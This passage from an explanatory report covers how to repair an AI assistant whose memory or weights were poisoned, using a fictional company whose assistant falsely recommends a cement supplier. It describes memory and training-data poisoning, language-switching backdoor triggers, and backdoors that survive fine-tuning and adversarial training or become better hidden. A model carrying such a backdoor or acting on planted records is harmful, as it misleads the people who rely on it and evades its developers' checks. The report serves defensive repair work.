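Following the arrows forward from the email gives the full list of items to check. The contract register isn't on the list because nothing from the note flowed into it. Hollin can rebuild the weekly summary from the register, restore the skill to its earlier version, correct the buyer and exclude the thumbs-up from training. If Hollin deleted only the note, the summary and the skill would still recommend Northmoor.

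Existing memory systems mostly don't follow these arrows. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems after a source record had been deleted, corrected or made obsolete by a software change. Between 69.8 and 94.3 per cent of the affected records remained available to the agent. The paper's own method withdraws every affected record before repairing any, which by design reduces the figure to zero if the graph is complete.

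Correcting a false record can save more of the material derived from it than deleting the record. In one of two sets of tests, the method rebuilt 45 per cent of the repairable records after a correction, compared with 22 per cent after a deletion. For example, replacing "Northmoor is the preferred supplier" with "Hollin has no preferred cement supplier" gives the software a statement it can use to rebuild the derived records.

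The graph's accuracy depends on the records used to build it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists tracking influence through summaries and paraphrases as an open problem. Azarafrooz describes how a secret can pass from a configuration file into a neutral weekly digest and then into an email attachment, with nothing to mark where it came from. The connection may also run through a database row, a shared file or a scheduled job, so a search limited to the memory store can miss it.

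The way an assistant summarises conversations affects how much memory is lost when messages are deleted. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* reports a test on ten long conversations in which deleting a message also deleted every memory derived from it. Deleting 1 per cent of the messages erased 73 per cent of the derived memories when the software summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8 per cent when it summarised four messages at a time. A summary of a whole session depends on every message in it, so deleting any one of them removes the entire summary.

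### Tests of memory repair

Until recently there was almost no evidence on how well memory repair works. *Always-On Agents*, published in June 2026, found that only 27 of 435 works offered a way to roll back a memory, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. Wang and colleagues published such figures two months later.

The researchers gave GPT-4o agents faulty memories in shopping, travel and customer support tasks, then identified the faulty memories for each repair method. Their own method follows a dependency graph, keeps anything with independent support, and redoes only the steps that affect the answer. They also asked the last question again using the repaired memory. The third column below combines their two results to give the share of cases that were right both times.

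| Repair method | Right after repair | Right both times | Useful memories kept | Average model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all memory | 41% | 33% | 0% | 4 |
| Delete every memory the agent had loaded | 34% | 19% | 79% | 4 |
| Let a model judge what to repair | 77% | 68% | 100% | 10 |
| Follow the graph, redo affected steps | 85% | 63% | 100% | 6 |
| Follow the graph, redo nearly all steps | 84% | 78% | 100% | 24 |

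Deleting everything worked poorly because the agents needed their good memories to answer correctly. Wang and colleagues' method did best on the first answer, but the model judge did better when the question came up again. Redoing nearly every step gave the most lasting repair but took about four times as many model calls. The extra calls are probably worthwhile when correcting a false supplier recommendation that many people may see.

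The experiment hardly tested the clean-up of derived memories, because 141 of the 143 candidates had independent support and the method quarantined none. The method's test for support is also lenient. A travel plan with a destination and a budget would pass even if a sound source supported only the destination. Hollin's weekly summary would also pass, because part of it came from the contract register, so Hollin should rebuild it instead of relying on the test.

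Asking an agent to clean its own memory is convenient, but the agent may miss the poison or delete necessary memories. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MemSecBench*, tested this with 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model, using a general request that didn't identify the poison. On average, the agents removed the poison in 86.3 per cent of poisoned cases, but removed it and kept every necessary memory in only 56.1 per cent.

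The success rate ranged from 21 to 93 per cent, and both extremes came from the same memory system, A-MEM, used with different agents. Hollin therefore can't judge its own set-up by the memory product alone and should practise on a copy.

Recording who supplied each note makes contamination easier to remove. In a test of seven procedures on 30 planted memories, *memorywire* (2026) found that deleting everything from untrusted sources worked best. This procedure scored 0.64, compared with 0.036 for a set of detectors that looked for suspicious content, on a scale where doing nothing and wiping the memory both score zero. The same author built the recovery tool and the benchmark, so these figures need independent confirmation.

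Every automatic method that left the rest of the memory intact failed when the poison was part of an otherwise accurate note from a trusted source. Deleting such a note also removes the accurate part, so a person has to edit the note.

An alternative is to restore a snapshot of the whole memory from before the attack. This doesn't require a dependency graph, but it discards every good note saved since the snapshot.

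### Restoring or retraining the weights

If the poison is in the weights, the surest fix is to restore a version from before the poisoning, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its GPT-4o update. This discards everything the model has learned since. Hollin can find the last clean version among the most recent 12 by testing one in the middle and repeatedly halving the range, which takes at most four rounds of questions and no training.

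The first version to give the false answer may not be the first poisoned one, because later training can strengthen a nearly dormant backdoor. Hollin should also check the data used for earlier updates.

Retraining a clean version of the model without the suspect data keeps more of what the model has learned, but it works only if the developer finds nearly all the poison. In experiments described in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, attackers had manipulated 1 per cent of the training data, and retraining failed to remove the harm even when the developer could identify 80 per cent of the manipulated examples. Schoepf and Foster (2024) also warn in *Potion* that retraining fails when too much poison is missed, because the remaining poison teaches the new model the trigger again.

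If an attacker planted 450 examples and Hollin found 80 per cent of them, 90 would remain, which was enough to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch languages. Dropping all the data from a suspect source, including examples that look harmless, would be safer.

### Why general retraining and unlearning fell short

Early attempts to repair poisoned models without rebuilding them had discouraging results. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) found that some backdoors survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger better instead of removing the behaviour.

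Approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing weights, did poorly too. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight such methods on an image classifier and most of them on GPT-2, a small language model. They gave each method every poisoned example and up to 10 per cent of the computation used for the original training. No method removed every kind of poison or consistently matched retraining.

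Some methods worked mainly on one kind of damage. When the poison had lowered the image classifier's general accuracy to 81.7 per cent, further training on clean data raised it to 87.7 per cent, close to the 89.2 per cent that retraining achieved. This usually failed against poison aimed at particular answers, so a developer who checked only general accuracy could wrongly conclude that the model was repaired.

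Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on much simpler models. Poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary ones do, so reversing their effect takes more training. They also move the weights in directions that clean examples hardly affect, so even long training on clean data may not undo the poison.

*Position* (2026) still says that unlearning methods often fail to remove poisoned behaviour, but it relies on this same study, whose language model had only 355 million parameters. Researchers have since tried a different approach.

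### Unlearning a backdoor nobody has found

Two studies from 2026 suggest that training a model to ignore one trigger can also weaken others. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) took six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each containing several backdoors, and trained each model on ordinary text in which one of the triggers appeared but nothing unusual followed.

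In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Removing the backdoors that changed text to capitals or lower case had the same effect. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds. Clean training for the same number of steps, 20, had no effect on any backdoor, so the suppression depended on the triggers in the training text.

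A defender could use this by planting a harmless backdoor and then removing it, hoping to remove an unknown one as well. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried this on agents built from one 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Planting the new backdoor erased about 56 per cent of the original ones. In some other cases, the old trigger survived and set off the new behaviour.

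The researchers then trained the agents to carry on with the user's task when the new trigger appeared. The original attack's success rate fell below 5 per cent in 21 of 22 runs. When they instead trained agents to announce that they had seen the trigger and refuse the harmful action, the rate fell below 5 per cent in 14 of 18 runs. They examined one model internally and found traces of the original trigger even though the behaviour had gone.

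These results are much better than those of 2024, but the researchers knew the original triggers, so they could check whether the repair had worked. A company with an unknown backdoor can't run that check. The repair would be reasonable to try on a model that has no clean earlier version, but the repaired model should still not make payments unsupervised.

Hollin has an easier problem because it knows what the false answer is. It could fine-tune the assistant on correct answers to questions about cement suppliers. In a similar case, about 100 corrective examples greatly weakened the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. But fine-tuning might leave related errors, such as a preference for Northmoor's other products, so restoring last month's weights is still better.

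### Tracing an answer to training examples

Once an investigator has a bad answer, influence functions offer a way to look for the training examples behind it. They estimate how the model would change if one example had counted for slightly more in training. A simple version gives each example z a score for its effect on the bad answer q:

score(z) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

The gradient g(z) describes how the model's error on the example changes with each of its weights, and g(q) is the same for the bad answer. H describes how the total training error curves around the finished model, and multiplying by its inverse corrects for directions in which the weights move more easily. A high score means training on the example made the bad answer more likely.

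An exact calculation is impossible for a large model. With 8 billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries, so researchers use approximations. Computing a gradient for every example also takes roughly as much computation as one pass through the training data. That is feasible for Hollin's 50,000 fine-tuning examples, but for a pretraining set it would take about as much computation as training the model again.

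*Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions to find poisoned training examples so that a developer can make the model unlearn them. When only a few hundred examples among millions are poisoned, even an accurate method would flag far more clean examples than poisoned ones. Suppose it finds 225 of 250 poisoned examples and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the clean ones. Among 5 million examples, it would flag about 5,000 clean ones, or 22 for each poisoned one it found, and reviewing every flagged example at one a minute would take 87 hours. Among Hollin's 50,000 examples, it would flag only about 50 clean ones.

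The method would still miss 25 poisoned examples, and ten have been enough to bias a model's poems. Its best use may be to identify a supplier or account so that the developer can remove everything it contributed.

### The cost of each repair at Hollin

Hollin's tests might show that the false recommendation came from memory or from the last monthly retraining. The table compares the staff time each case would take, assuming that the note led to 12 other records, that 300 of the month's 4,000 ratings concerned suppliers, and that 24 people had received the false recommendation.

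| Task | Fault in memory | Fault in the last retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Find where the fault lies | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Check suspect material | 2 hours (12 records, 10 minutes each) | 10 hours (300 ratings, 2 minutes each) |
| Test the repaired assistant | 1 hour | 7 hours (about 200 changed answers, 2 minutes each) |
| Contact the people affected | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Total | 7 hours | 21 hours |

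Retraining on the checked ratings would add about two hours on one GPU, at the rate assumed for Hollin's earlier fine-tuning. Staff would use last month's version in the meantime. If the poisoned data had entered three updates ago, Hollin would have to check about 900 ratings and repeat three rounds of training, which would take about 41 hours of staff time in total.

The low estimate for the memory repair holds only if Hollin catches the note before the next retraining. After that, Hollin would have to do both repairs. The estimate also depends on having a log of what each session loaded. Without one, somebody would have to read through the general notes, the wiki and the chat history by hand.

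### Testing again and telling people

A correct answer straight after the repair isn't enough to confirm that the repair worked, as the repeated questions in Wang and colleagues' experiment showed. Hollin should ask about cement suppliers in several wordings, from different employees' accounts, with memory and search switched back on. If 60 attempts produce no false recommendation, the true rate for such questions is probably below 5 per cent. Hollin should repeat the test a week later and after the next retraining, in case a derived note or a missed rating brings the claim back.

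Hollin should contact everyone who received the false recommendation, not only the six people who reported it. The message should include the false claim, the dates and the correct information, and ask whether anyone acted on the claim. Restoring a memory or a model won't cancel cement orders already placed, so the purchasing team has to review the orders placed with Northmoor during that time. The employee who opened the supplier's email may have done nothing wrong, and will be more willing to help trace the contamination if nobody begins by accusing them.
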